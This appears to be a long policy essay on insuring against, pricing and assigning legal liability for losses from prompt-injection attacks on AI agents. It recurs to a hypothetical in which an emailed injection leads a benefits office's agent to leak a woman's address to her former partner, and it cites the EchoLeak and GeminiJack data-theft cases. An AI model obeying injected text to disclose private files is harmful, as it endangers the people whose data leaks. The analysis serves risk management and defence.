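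GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) found that 86% of high-risk properties lacked federal flood insurance. An estimated 43% of properties inside the mapped flood zones had flood insurance, compared with 2% outside. About 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the zones, partly because the maps generally leave out flooding from heavy rain. Hurricane Helene flooded inland counties around Asheville, North Carolina, in 2024, and PropertyCasualty360's *Today's flood risk reality spotlights systemic shortfalls* (2026) reports that only 1% to 2% of residents there had flood insurance. Some of them probably assumed that being outside the zones meant they were safe, much as a buyer might assume that a certified AI system is safe.

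The programme is also politically fragile. NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026), from the American home builders' association, reports that the latest renewal lasts only until 11 December 2026. Congress had already passed 35 short extensions since 2017. If its authority lapses, the programme cannot sell new policies.

Moving the policies to private insurers would not necessarily help. A council that advises the president on FEMA proposed this in May 2026 for areas where private insurers have the capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) warns that private insurers might insure the safer houses and leave the government with the rest. An insurer of AI agents could do the same, covering agents that suggest meeting times and declining those that read benefit files.

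These figures are better evidence against underpricing than against flood insurance itself. The building rules seem to work where towns enforce them, and the financial trouble comes largely from discounts that Congress ordered. But any government that required insurance for AI agents would face similar pressure to keep premiums low, especially from small firms and public bodies.

### Flood Re

Britain subsidises flood insurance differently, through Flood Re, a not-for-profit scheme that insurers run and finance. A householder buys an ordinary home policy from a private insurer, which since April 2016 has been able to pass the flood risk to Flood Re. The scheme charges the insurer a fixed price, based on the home's council tax band rather than its flood risk, and reimburses the insurer for any flood claim. A levy on all home insurers covers the shortfall, so households at low risk of flooding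 help to pay for those at high risk.

Flood Re has two limits that the American programme lacks. It excludes homes built since 1 January 2009, so a developer can't rely on subsidised insurance to sell new houses on a flood plain. It is also due to end in 2039, when premiums are supposed to reflect each home's risk. That gives households and the government time to make the riskiest homes more resistant to flooding.

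A similar cut-off could work for AI agents. A government might subsidise insurance for systems already in use, but not for any built after a certain date without proper access controls. The need for help would be much smaller, though, because an office can replace an agent within a year or two, while a house can stand for a century.

The 2039 end date may be hard to keep. In 2012 the US Congress voted to phase out several flood insurance discounts quickly. In 2014, after complaints and before most of the increases had taken effect, it slowed the process for most main homes. British politicians may face the same complaints as 2039 approaches.

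### The case for insuring what cannot be prevented

Flood insurance lets people live in places that could flood, on condition that they build higher and pay something towards the damage. Banning houses in all such places would empty much of New Orleans. The argument for insuring AI agents is similar. If the benefits office holds out for an agent that nobody can ever trick, its residents will keep waiting for replies. It can start now if it puts sensible limits on the agent and sets money aside for the remaining losses.

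Many firms seem to want insurance for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for insuring AI agents, cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI adoption because they feared errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. The second figure is weak evidence that they would buy it, because it is easy to want insurance before seeing the price.

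Insurance also makes money available when something goes wrong. A flooded household without insurance has to rely on its savings and whatever relief the government decides to give. A small supplier whose agent leaked 10,000 case files might go bankrupt, leaving the office with a worthless contract and the residents with no compensation. An insurer collects regular premiums from many customers, each with a small chance of disaster, so it can pay for a loss that would ruin any one of them.

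That bill puts a price on exposure. A premium can rise with each extra file an agent can open, whereas a certificate is normally pass or fail. If an insurer charges the office much more for an agent that sends its own replies than for one that only writes drafts, the manager can compare the difference with the cost of the clerks' time. If even the cheaper policy costs more than the agent saves, the office has a good financial reason not to deploy the agent. Insurance can therefore lead a buyer to avoid a risk as well as to accept one, if the price is roughly right.

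The flood programme's best results come from the standards attached to the insurance, since a policy on its own only changes who pays for the damage. Horn cites a 2019 study which found that each dollar of federal grants for reducing damage from natural hazards saves society about $6, and each dollar spent on stronger building codes saves $11. An insurer or government that followed the flood model would refuse cover to an agent with no access controls, as the NFIP refuses cover in towns with no building rules.

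Prompt injection shares two other features with floods. The risk cannot be removed, as far as anyone knows, and new cases keep appearing. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* agrees with David C on the first point. In December 2025, eleven months after researchers found EchoLeak, Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) described GeminiJack, a flaw that let attackers use text hidden in a shared document to steal data during an employee's ordinary search.

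The deployer can also choose how much to expose, as a builder can choose where to build. The deployer can reduce that exposure faster, since the office can withdraw its agent's access to case files in minutes, while moving a family off a flood plain takes years.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a flood, an attacker can adapt to a defence. Raising a house does not affect the height of the next flood, but an attacker who faces a better filter can write a better email. Adaptive attacks have often succeeded where attacks prepared in advance failed.

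A 1% annual risk estimate would therefore be much less informative for an agent than for a house. The estimate for a house is based on rainfall, rivers and the shape of the land, while the estimate for an agent would depend on who had tried to attack it so far and could rise sharply the day after someone published a new attack technique. Attackers also choose their targets, so a public map of the most exposed agents and the data each could reach would help criminals even more than insurers.

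The comparison is much better suited to controls that work no matter what an email contains. The benefits office's rule about opening only the sender's file is like a raised floor. An insurer could reasonably give a large discount for that rule, but should be much more cautious about discounts for filters.

### A hazard that changes within months

Flood risk changes as the climate warms and towns grow, mostly over years or decades, yet FEMA's maps still fall behind. AI suppliers can replace a model within weeks, so a hazard map of AI agents that took five years to draw would describe products no longer in use.

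An insurer could respond by shortening policies or requiring customers to report any change of model or tools. Quarterly tests, like those for AIUC-1, would also help. These measures add to the cost, and they don't help with an attack that someone invents just after a test.

Insurers also have little claims history for AI agents, which have been in wide use for only a few years. The flood programme has decades of claims, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that even ordinary cyber insurance relies on sparse incident data. Some of the best-documented attacks on AI agents, including EchoLeak, caused no known loss. An early premium would rest largely on the insurer's judgement, and so would a buyer's decision to deploy if it were based on that premium.

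### One flaw in many offices

A flood damages a limited area, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering homes in different places. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, explains that if an insurer has customers in both Ohio and Florida, one hurricane will not damage all their homes. It argues that cyber insurers cannot spread their risk this way because a cyber attack can reach firms of any size, in any industry and any place. Two benefits offices a thousand miles apart may use the same model, so a prompt injection email that works on one may work on the other the same afternoon. When many policyholders suffer losses together from a shared cause, insurers call them correlated losses.

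FDD somewhat overstates the contrast. Floods are also correlated, which is why private insurers stopped covering them, and an insurer of agents could spread its risk across different suppliers and designs. That might not help much, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most successful emails also worked on other companies' models. Differences in what each agent is allowed to do would probably protect the insurer better.

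The United States handled correlated flood losses by letting its flood insurance programme borrow from the Treasury. For cyber catastrophes, FDD favours federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The flood programme's debt is a reason to decide in advance who would repay such help, and to charge realistic premiums from the start.

### Losses that fall on other people

The owner of a flooded house usually holds the policy, suffers the damage and receives the payment. The benefits office would hold the policy, but the former partner would suffer the worst of the harm if the agent revealed her address.

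This weakens the argument about price. A premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm done. If the former partner never finds out how the man got her address, or cannot afford a lawyer, her loss doesn't lead to a claim and so doesn't raise the premium. The office might then see a low price and conclude that the agent was safe enough. The office also has less incentive to take care because it doesn't bear the full loss, a problem known as moral hazard that existed before it bought any insurance.

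It also weakens the argument about compensation. A policy for the office's own costs would pay for investigators and lawyers but would pay her nothing. Liability insurance, which covers claims by other people, could pay her, but only if the office accepted that it owed her money or a court decided that it did. Homeowners with flood insurance claim on their own policies and do not have to show that anyone was at fault.

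A dam is a closer comparison than a house on a flood plain. The operator benefits from the dam, but the people downstream would drown if it failed. Governments set safety standards for large dams and inspect them, whatever insurance the operator has. The former partner is in a similar position to the people downstream, so the rule that keeps the agent out of her file matters more to her than how much insurance the office has.

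## How insurers price and cover prompt-injection losses

Insurance might do little for the former partner, but the benefits office has its own costs after a leak, including investigators, lawyers and any compensation it owes. An insurer that covers some of these costs has to estimate how often attacks will succeed, how much each successful attack will cost, and how many customers might claim at once.

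### A premium for the benefits office

The basic formula for a premium is:

premium = (frequency × insured severity) ÷ target loss ratio

Frequency is the expected number of incidents a year. Insured severity is the average amount the insurer pays per incident. It is lower than the full loss because a policy has a deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder pays first, and a limit, the most the insurer will pay. The target loss ratio is the share of premiums the insurer plans to pay out in claims. The rest covers staff, commissions, the cost of capital and profit.

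The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the office expects 0.04 serious incidents a year, or one every 25 years. In nine incidents out of ten, the agent leaks a few files and the office loses $100,000. In the tenth, the agent leaks thousands of files and the office loses $4.1 million. The average incident costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer offers a policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $2 million limit.

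| Incident | Expected number a year | Total loss | Office pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.036 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Large | 0.004 | $4.1 million | $2.1 million | $2 million |
| Average cost per year | | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The insurer pays nothing towards a small loss, because the deductible absorbs all of it. It pays $2 million for one incident in ten, so the insured severity is $200,000. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the premium is:

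(0.04 × $200,000) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $13,300

The office still has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Including the premium, its average annual cost is about $25,300, which is $5,300 more than without insurance, but a large incident would cost it $2.1 million instead of $4.1 million. The policy is sensible for an office that could not cover a $4.1 million loss itself, but a poor purchase for a national government, which could. A $4 million limit would double the premium to about $26,700 and reduce the office's expected loss to $4,000 a year.

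The premium in this example depends only on large incidents, so it would stay the same if small ones became three times as common. A leak of one woman's address would probably count as small, so the office could not judge from a low premium how often its agent might cause such a leak.

Safeguards against large leaks do lower the price. If the rule restricting the agent to the sender's file cut the frequency of large incidents by three-quarters, the premium would fall to about $3,300. The office could compare the $10,000 saving with the cost of the extra work the rule creates for clerks.

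### Estimating the frequency

The 0.04 is the weakest number in the calculation. By the rule of three, an insurer would need about 750 policy-years without a large claim to be 95% confident that large incidents happen at most 0.004 times a year. With 50 customers like the office, that would take 15 years, and suppliers would have replaced their models many times by then.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes basing prices on test results until insurers have enough claims data. Its formula multiplies probability, severity and the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk of many claims at once. It divides that figure by one minus the profit margin to get the price. Performance tests supply the probability, and attack tests help to estimate the worst loss by showing what an attacker can make the agent do.

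This works better for an agent's ordinary mistakes than for prompt injection. An agent that misquotes a benefit rule once in 1,000 test replies will probably do so about as often in use. The number of successful injections also depends on how many people attack the office and how skilled they are, which no test of the agent can measure. The paper predicts that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI.

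Its advice on discounts is easier to follow. It recommends charging customers less if they use designs such as CaMeL than if they rely on filters that a creative attacker can get past. It also suggests basing premiums on how much a customer uses its agents, so that an office whose agents answer ten emails a day pays less than one whose agents answer 10,000.

### One flaw and 1,000 policies

Suppose the insurer sells the same policy to 1,000 offices and collects $13.3 million a year in premiums. It can expect about 40 incidents a year, about four of them large, and about $8 million in claims. If incidents at different offices are independent, claims will exceed premiums in roughly one year in nine, and a year with ten or more large claims, costing at least $20 million, will come only about once in 120 years.

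Now suppose all 1,000 offices use the same agent, and each year there is a 4% chance that someone finds a flaw that causes an incident at every office. The average is still 40 incidents a year, but in 24 years out of 25 there are none, and in the other year there are 1,000. If a tenth of those incidents are large, the insurer owes about $200 million, which is 15 years of premiums. If the flaw causes a large leak at every office, the insurer owes $2 billion.

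The insurer would get little warning from its own records. It would have about a two-thirds chance of going ten years without a claim, and might then conclude that it was charging too much. A competitor that drew the same conclusion could charge less and take the insurer's customers.

To pay claims in the bad year, the insurer needs almost $190 million beyond that year's premiums. Investors who wanted an 8% annual return for putting this money at risk would expect about $15 million a year, which is more than the insurer's entire premium income. Premiums would have to roughly double, even though the average loss had not changed.

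A real insurer would face something between these extremes, since its customers would use different suppliers and give their agents different permissions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most developers keep a backup model from another company, and suppliers usually fix dangerous flaws quickly. But it also reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. A backup model helps in an outage, but switching to it cannot undo a leak.

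### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner listed criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to six and applies them to AI. The table gives the paper's ratings for hallucination (an AI system inventing facts), the lethal trifecta (the combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication), and many firms' dependence on a few models.

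| Criterion | Hallucination | Lethal trifecta | Dependence on a few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how likely and how costly losses are | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| One customer's loss is independent of another's | Met | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a ceiling | Met | Met | Not met |
| Customers will pay a price that insurers can accept | Met | Partly met | Not met |
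| Losses do not come from deliberate acts or from carelessness that the insurance encourages | Met | Partly met | Met |

The trifecta only partly meets the first criterion because the deployer chose to give the agent all three capabilities. Leung and colleagues conclude that the deployer should first try to remove one, and that an insurer should check the agent's permissions before offering cover. The risk is still insurable, just as insurers cover wooden houses against fire at a higher price even though the homeowners chose to live in them.

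Leung and colleagues' score for independence seems generous. It fits the man who writes to one office about his former partner, but not a criminal who sends the same email to 1,000 offices. They consider shared failures separately, under dependence on a few models, but an insurer that covers prompt injection takes on both kinds of loss in one policy.

### Policies that do not mention AI

After a leak, most organisations will turn first to the insurance they already have. An older policy that does not mention AI losses may still cover them. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Policyholders did not pay separately for this cover, and they cannot be sure they have it.

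The office's best hope would be a cyber policy, which typically pays for the investigation and other costs of a data breach. The dispute might depend on whether there was "unauthorized access to a Computer System", a phrase that Leung and colleagues use to illustrate the uncertainty about coverage. The insurer could point out that anyone may email the office and that the agent had permission to open the file. The office could reply that the man had no right to the file and used the agent to get it.

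Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurers to remain the main payers for prompt-injection losses, because stolen data and similar results fit the wording of cyber policies. Specialist AI policies would cover losses that cyber policies normally don't, such as those from an agent's wrong answers. If the supplier was at fault, its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional or technical work, might also pay.

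The parties might also disagree about how many incidents there were. Suppose one injected email makes the agent leak 30 residents' files over a week, at a cost of $100,000 each. If this counts as one incident under the example policy, the insurer pays its full $2 million and the office pays the remaining $1 million, which includes one deductible. If the leaks count as 30 incidents, none exceeds the deductible, and the office pays the whole $3 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

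Property insurers had a similar problem after the destructive NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017. Their policies had not mentioned cyber attacks, and they had not charged for the risk. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded by requiring insurers to state whether they covered such losses. AI has no equivalent rule. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, in which policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes across several types of insurance.

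Silent coverage can help a buyer, because courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. But a court case can take years, and the office would need to pay investigators within days.

### Exclusions

Many insurers are removing the ambiguity by adding exclusions, which are policy terms that remove a named kind of loss from cover. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from 1 January 2026. Their definition of generative AI is a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", which includes any agent built on a language model.

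This could matter a great deal if the man finds his former partner and attacks her, the worst harm in the example. General liability insurance usually covers claims for bodily injury, and cyber policies often exclude them. If she sues the office, its general liability insurer may refuse to pay because the injury arose out of AI, and its cyber insurer may refuse because the claim is for bodily injury.

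The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further than Verisk by filing an "absolute AI exclusion" for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. Leung and colleagues judged that this wording excluded 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied, compared with three for Verisk's. However, they counted Verisk's exclusions narrowly and warn that a literal reading could exclude many more. American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

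Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing in August 2026 to exclude AI risk. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered.

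Erin Kenneally, whose company offers underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, said on a podcast that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers can learn little about an AI agent's risk from the controls that earn discounts on cyber insurance. Kenneally's company would benefit if insurers believed this.

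Broad AI exclusions create disputes about which losses they cover. If a clerk uses an AI tool to correct the grammar in a letter and then posts it to the wrong address, the insurer might argue that the loss arose out of AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording.

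An insurer has a reasonable case for excluding a risk it never charged for. A clear exclusion also helps the office if it reads the policy before the agent goes live, because it can then buy other cover, restrict the agent or not use it.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses and promises to pay for them. Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance products on the market in May 2026. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged from public material whether the product covered the threat (affirmative), excluded it or left the matter unclear (silent). They found no public position on 969 combinations. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions.

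These percentages come from insurers' public claims, not their contracts. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page mentioned it, without seeing the policy wording, so they treat the affirmative share as an upper limit. The result also depends on the choice of products. Fourteen of the 26 were AI policies or additions to other policies, so an organisation with only ordinary insurance should expect much less cover than 52.7% suggests.

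The researchers judged that Armilla, Munich Re, AIUC and Testudo all claim to cover both direct and indirect prompt injection. No product affirmatively covered the lethal trifecta, but the trifecta is a way of setting up an agent, and a policy could pay for a theft that results from it without naming it. Insurers do not yet seem to price an agent's configuration directly, so the office might pay the same premium whether its agent could open one file or all of them.

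The main products differ considerably. Armilla sells liability insurance for AI errors and agent failures, backed by Lloyd's insurers, and raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Under it, a supplier guarantees its customers that its AI will perform to a stated level, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. This suits failures measured as an average, such as an error rate above 5%, better than a single event such as the leak of one file.

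AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million to companies that hold its AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy this way, which covers the actions of its voice agents when customers deploy them. AIUC's chief executive said that "leading insurers" were confident in the approach, but InsurTech Insights names none of them and gives no price or limit for the policy. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, so a $50 million limit would come to less than $17 per agent, and a flaw in the platform could affect far more organisations than the 1,000 offices in the example.

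Outsiders cannot yet check how well these policies pay. Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the AI products, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. Insurers may have paid claims privately, but a buyer cannot use those payments to judge a policy.

The available cover also matches recorded incidents poorly. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although insurers claim to cover it in seven products. They claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat, in only three. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure it, though public records would tend to miss a slow decline in accuracy.

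### Deposits instead of insurance

A supplier could also set aside its own money for customers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the supplier make a specific promise and lock a deposit in a program on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter. The supplier of the benefits office's agent, for example, might promise that the agent will reply only to the address registered for a case.

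Software records each action the agent takes and sends the office a signed digital fingerprint of the record, so the office can detect later changes. If the office finds a broken promise, it files a claim and puts down a smaller deposit, which it loses if the claim fails. An independent verifier then checks the record. If the promise was broken, or the supplier does not produce a matching record within three days, the program pays the office a fixed sum.

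In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The share rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded approvals and other important facts in a fixed format. In compliant runs, the system falsely reported about 7% of the violations it could have reported.

This arrangement avoids most arguments about policy wording, and nobody has to estimate how often attacks will succeed. But it does not pool risk, because the money comes from one supplier. In the paper's example, the deposit is ten times the payment for one claim. If a shared flaw hit 1,000 offices, ten would be paid and the rest would wait for the supplier to add more money. The former partner would receive nothing, because only claimants registered for that session can claim.

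A customer could also attack its own agent to collect the payment. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think the promise should hold whoever attacks the agent. That is reasonable when ordinary software enforces the rule on addresses, but it would be expensive for a supplier that relied on the model to refuse.

### The plan in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

The July 2026 paper sets out how insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which would profit from several of the paper's recommendations, including that insurers reward certification and that governments consider recognising private standards when they buy AI systems. The paper discloses this interest. Its contributors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers, though they do not all endorse every claim.

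The plan has eight parts: shared incident records, research into correlated losses, technical standards, clearer contracts, customer assessment, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling. Each part depends on others. If a standard required the benefits office to keep a full log of its agent's actions, an investigator could find the email that caused a leak. The insurer could then decide whether the policy covered the loss, and add the incident to a shared database that helped other insurers set prices.

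Insurers have usually kept such data to themselves because it helps them compete. The paper argues that private data about AI will lose its value within months, so insurers would gain more from sharing it. According to the paper, goodwill probably won't be enough, partly because insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information from people who might sue them. It therefore recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

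The plan also calls for model developers to share information about how their customers use AI, such as which model a customer runs and how often its agents make payments or take other important actions. If the office connected its agent to the payments system, the insurer could find out at once and change the price. A public body would have to consider whether this information might reveal anything about its residents.

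The paper advises insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because one failure could produce thousands of claims. This exclusion could remove much of the cover the office needs. David C argues that prompt injection exploits a weakness in the way all language models work, so an insurer could claim that almost every successful injection is a failure of the underlying model and refuse to pay.

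The paper proposes keeping such exclusions narrow and using logs to decide whether the model or the customer's set-up caused a loss. With prompt injection, both will often be causes, since the model followed the injected instruction and the customer gave it access to the file. A buyer should therefore ask for wording that expressly covers prompt injection, even when the weakness lies in the model.

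The target of billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 looks ambitious, since the largest AI policies now offer about $50 million. Cyber insurance has had about three decades to develop, yet according to the paper it pays only 28% of an insured business's losses from the average breach. The paper expresses hope that AI insurers can learn faster from the mistakes of cyber insurance.

### Government backstops

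A government backstop is a public promise to pay insured losses above a set level. The usual American precedent is terrorism insurance. Before the attacks of September 2001, many property policies covered terrorism without a realistic charge for it. The attacks caused about $42 billion of property losses in 2026 dollars, and insurers then began excluding terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their loans, so aircraft stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. The federal government created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, and private insurers returned to the market.

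*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a disaster involving AI could cause a similar retreat, but describes the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cites evidence that the programme has made policyholders less careful.

It is more favorable to the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for American nuclear power stations. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. A similar scheme for AI could make the large developers share the middle layer, so that they pay for some of the damage from flaws in their models. They are better able to fix those flaws than a benefits office is.

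Suppose the government provides a backstop for the 1,000 offices in the example, agreeing to pay insured losses above $50 million a year. If incidents are independent, claims will almost never reach that level. If all the offices share one flaw, taxpayers will pay $150 million in the bad year. That averages $6 million a year, or three-quarters of the expected claims.

If the government charged nothing for this, it would subsidise offices that all depended on the same agent and give them less reason to choose different ones. A fee of $6,000 per policy would cover the expected cost, provided politicians did not reduce it as Congress reduced flood insurance premiums.

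A loss of $200 million would not justify a backstop in any case, since insurers can spread losses of that size through reinsurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private markets will provide some cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion. At an average insured cost of $200,000 per office, a single flaw would have to hit 250,000 similar offices to cause $50 billion in insured losses. This is conceivable because the same few models are widely used, but no prompt injection has come close to causing losses that large.

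Leung and colleagues expect six arrangements to appear in sequence, with a government backstop last. Contractual promises from model developers and the use of more than one model would come first, followed by mutual pools, in which similar organisations insure one another. Reinsurance pools would come next, and then catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs. The event must be easy to measure. An outage would qualify, but a file leak by an agent might not, because the service can appear to work normally.

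A group of cities could set up a mutual insurance pool for their benefits offices without waiting for a national scheme. They could agree on minimum safeguards and buy reinsurance for the largest losses. But if they also bought the same AI agent together to save money, one malicious email could lead to claims from every member.

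## Whether liability and insurance make firms more careful

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, so insurance matters only when the policyholder is legally liable. If the man in the benefits-office example finds his former partner's address in a reply and attacks her, he is liable. But he may have no money, and she would then have to claim against the office, the supplier or the developer of the language model. The liability rule a court applies to them determines whether she is compensated and affects how careful they are beforehand.

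### Negligence

Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

The office in the insurance example expects 0.04 incidents a year, at an average cost of $500,000 each. Suppose residents suffer this whole loss, and a control costing $8,000 a year would halve the number of incidents. The control would prevent $10,000 of harm a year (0.02 × $500,000), so an office without it is negligent and owes the residents compensation.

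Courts rarely have such exact figures, so they usually consider what a sensible organisation would have done, and official warnings are good evidence of that. The office would struggle to defend letting its agent open every file, because the NCSC has told organisations to assume that injection will sometimes work. The supplier would find it hard to explain why it left out a simple rule on file access. The model's developer has a better defence if it published its attack success rates and warned its customers, since nobody knows how to stop every attack. Courts often reduce compensation for claimants who were careless, but the former partner did nothing wrong.

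A deployer can't easily blame the software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

That customer had a screenshot as evidence, but the former partner would have to find out how the man got her address, obtain the agent's logs and pay an expert to explain them. If the office belongs to an American city, state law may also cap her claim or bar it.

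### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The table compares the rules for the same office, assuming that every injured resident claims and receives full compensation.

| Rule | Does the office buy the control? | Annual cost to the office | Annual loss left with residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $0 | $20,000 |
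| Negligence | Yes | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $18,000 | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the office to buy the control, but only strict liability makes it pay for the $10,000 of harm that the control doesn't prevent. This affects whether the office uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $15,000 a year in staff time. Under negligence, the agent costs the office only $8,000, so the office deploys it, although the total cost to the office and residents is $18,000. Under strict liability, the office would lose $3,000 a year by using the agent, so it would leave its email to clerks.

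The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980, and it applies well to prompt injection because even a careful deployer will have some incidents. But strict liability can deter too much. If faster replies are worth another $10,000 a year to residents, the agent's total benefit is $25,000 and its cost is $18,000. The office turns it down anyway, because it counts only its own $15,000 saving.

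### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under that rule, the resident should not bear the loss, because she can't inspect the agent or opt out of it.

The supplier is probably best placed to provide the rule that limits the agent to the sender's file. If it can build the rule once for $200,000 and sell it to 1,000 offices, the cost is $200 per office, far less than the $8,000 each would spend on its own control. The office is better placed to prevent losses that depend on local decisions, such as connecting the agent to the payments system or switching off a safeguard. The developer can make its model harder to fool for every customer at once, but it doesn't know what files an office has connected. The developer should bear losses that come from concealing a known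 weakness, for example.

This division is sensible in principle but hard to apply when all three parties could have done more to prevent an incident. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. Dividing responsibility wrongly can make firms less careful. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) modelled agents that operate inside people's online accounts and found that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when other people bear part of the harm.

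### Suppliers that cannot pay

A supplier can ignore losses larger than its own wealth. Suppose the law makes a supplier with $1 million in assets strictly liable for all the harm at the office. A small incident costs it $100,000, as before. A large one causes $4.1 million of harm, but the supplier can lose only its $1 million. Its expected cost is therefore:

(0.036 × $100,000) + (0.004 × $1 million) = $7,600 a year

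A control that halves the number of incidents prevents $10,000 of harm but saves the supplier only $3,800, so the supplier won't spend $8,000 on it. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. The problem gets worse with more customers, because once a few claims have bankrupted the supplier, the rest cost its owners nothing.

A government could require suppliers to carry liability insurance, as most governments do with drivers. An insurer would then have to pay if the supplier's promise failed, which gives it a reason to care about the control. The government could also let victims claim from the model's developer, which is usually much richer than the supplier but may have had little to do with the mistake.

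### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

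ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

If the former partner lived in the EU, she could use the directive to claim against the supplier for injuries from an assault or for medically recognised psychological harm. She could not use it to claim for the leak itself, and a resident could not use it to claim for money she lost because the agent misstated her entitlement. The directive would not apply to the office unless the office had substantially modified the agent.

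She would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The supplier could argue that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection. Her better argument is that people can expect an agent not to open one resident's file at another's request, because suppliers know how to prevent that. The directive excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022.

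Under the directive, a court can also order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. The supplier can't reduce what it owes the claimant by blaming the attacker, or exclude that liability by contract.

She could sue the office for the leak itself under EU data protection law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen the data of millions of people. It held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, though the theft alone did not prove it inadequate, and that fear of misuse can count as damage. This is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed, which would help a claimant who has never seen the office's logs.

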